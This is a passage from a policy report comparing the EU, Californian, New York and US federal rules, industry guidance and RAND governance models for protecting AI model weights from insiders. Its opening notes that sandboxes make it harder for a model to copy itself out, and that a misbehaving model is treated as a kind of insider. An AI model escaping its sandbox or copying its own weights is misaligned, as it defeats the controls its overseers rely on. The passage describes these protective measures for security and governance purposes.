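- sandboxes, sealed-off computing environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out
- checks of training data for signs of tampering

The code includes the third item because it treats a misbehaving model as a kind of insider. It also calls for a register of every device that holds unreleased weights, a review at least every six months of who may use them, and inspections of sensitive workplaces for unauthorised people or devices. A signatory can substitute other measures that achieve the same aims.

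OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which includes these measures, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the duty in the Act applies to all five companies if they offer such models in Europe. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta can satisfy the Act in its own way but would have to show that its way is adequate.

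California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer "by internal or external parties", so it has to address insiders. But the law sets no security standard, so a company could describe weak protection and still comply. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company must also report certain incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but it has to report a theft of weights under this rule only if the theft leads to death or injury. For example, the rule wouldn't require a company to report that an engineer had sold a model to a foreign government if the sale caused no death or injury.

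California's SB 53 can make a company's promise enforceable, but only if the promise is in the framework the law requires the company to publish. Anthropic says it addresses such legal requirements in separate compliance frameworks, so the stronger-sounding passages of its Responsible Scaling Policy may not be enforceable under the law.

New York's RAISE Act, amended to be close to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish how they handle severe risks, including the security of their models, and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

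The US defence authorisation act for 2026 works through government contracts instead. It requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for its AI suppliers, covering insider threats, tampering, theft and supply-chain weaknesses, and to include it in its contracting rules. The Pentagon can enforce the framework once it is in a supplier's contract, but the framework does not bind developers that sell nothing to the Pentagon.

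In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It isn't legally enforceable. An auditor who examined how a company restricts its own staff could fill a gap, but "internal controls" is a broad term and may not include those restrictions.

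The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, also offers voluntary guidance. Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* recommends that companies:

- limit each person's access and require two or more administrators for the most sensitive operations
- keep accurate records of everyone's logins and permissions
- log what people do and look for unusual activity
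- label sensitive information
- train staff about insider threats, so that colleagues hold one another to account

The list of insider measures doesn't include background checks or help for an employee under pressure. Its last item relies on colleagues to speak up, but the American research on security clearances found that they seldom do. The Frontier Model Forum describes its recommendations as a starting point that may not suit every firm.

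| Rule | What it asks for | Who can enforce it | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adequate cybersecurity; the voluntary code spells out insider measures | European Commission | 2 August 2026 |
| SB 53, California | A published framework that covers internal threats to weights | State attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | A published framework that includes security | State attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
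| US defence authorisation act for 2026 | Security of AI suppliers, including insider risk | Pentagon, through contracts | When a contract includes the framework |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | Nobody | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| Frontier Model Forum guidance | An insider-threat programme | Nobody | Already available |

### Will companies secure themselves without compulsion?

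These rules are a patchwork, and researchers at RAND have considered what a more deliberate system might look like. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American systems for enforcing security in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government and AI companies. They propose four models:

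| Model | How it would work | Penalty for falling short | Security achieved | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress makes standards compulsory for all high-risk developers; officials inspect them and try to break in | Rising penalties, up to suspension of operations | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers must meet standards in order to sell to the government | Loss of the authorisation | Medium | Medium |
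| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards and outside auditors check them | Loss of the certificate, and publicity | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own practices; the government offers intelligence, test attacks and staff vetting | None | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, since none of the four models exists for AI in this form. Their more useful finding is that such systems need a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties to work. When one of these is weak, security has more gaps. SB 53 has penalties but lets each company write its own requirements. The White House accord provides for an auditor but no penalty. The EU comes closest to having all four, though its requirements are flexible and its power to impose fines is only months old.

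The best-known case for compulsion comes from Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and now runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous uses of AI. In his talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (February 2024), Ladish accepted that companies have good commercial reasons to guard their models. He thought these reasons would take them to RAND's level 3 and perhaps, in a few cases, level 4, but not to level 5, the level needed to resist a leading state. He guessed that level 5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. If only one company paid this, it would fall behind its rivals.

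Well over two years ago, Ladish made an informed guess that most companies were between levels 2 and 3. Companies have since done a good deal more on security, mostly voluntarily. Anthropic had two part-time security staff in 2022 and a few dozen by early 2024, and by May 2025 more than one in twenty of its employees worked on security. But OpenAI reportedly moved engineers to security in August 2026, just after the Hugging Face and Hacktron break-ins, which suggests that a company can act faster after an embarrassing break-in than it does to prevent one.

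Mitch and colleagues warn that strict mandatory rules could slow innovation, shut out small firms and weaken American companies against foreign ones. They also point out that industry understands the technical problems and may take more care over standards it helped to write. Mandatory rules don't guarantee security, either. Two of Ladish's own examples are Chinese thefts of designs for the F-35 fighter and of the US government's background-investigation records. The government had strong reasons to protect both, but the thieves got the F-35 designs through less secure contractors.

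The two sides disagree more about spies than about ordinary insiders. A company that wants to stay in business has reason to stop an engineer who takes files to a rival, and level 3 is meant for that. It has much less reason to pay for protection against an engineer whom a foreign intelligence service directs, because much of the harm would fall on other people. Anthropic also excluded such insiders from ASL-3. The case for government-enforced standards is therefore strongest for protection against state-backed insiders, and Anthropic now says its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the leading developers.

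### Does anyone require safe self-reporting?

None of these laws, codes or company frameworks is known to require a safe channel for employees to report that they themselves have been compromised. The EU code's training would teach employees to report insider threats, but the code includes no assurances for an employee who has become one. SB 53's anonymous channel is for reporting dangers from the developer's activities. The US rules for people with security clearances require some self-reports but don't guarantee leniency.

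Anthropic has come closest to the idea. It says its October 2024 plans for ASL-3 included an insider-threat programme "to incentivize risk reporting", but the plans were non-binding and didn't specify the incentive. Under the current policy, staff can choose who receives a report of a possible breach, and since February 2026 they have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a breach. An engineer could use that route to raise their own mistake. But Anthropic promises only to protect people from retaliation for reporting, not to treat them more leniently for what they admit. The process also doesn't cover secrets unrelated to the policy, such as an old fraud, that a blackmailer might use.
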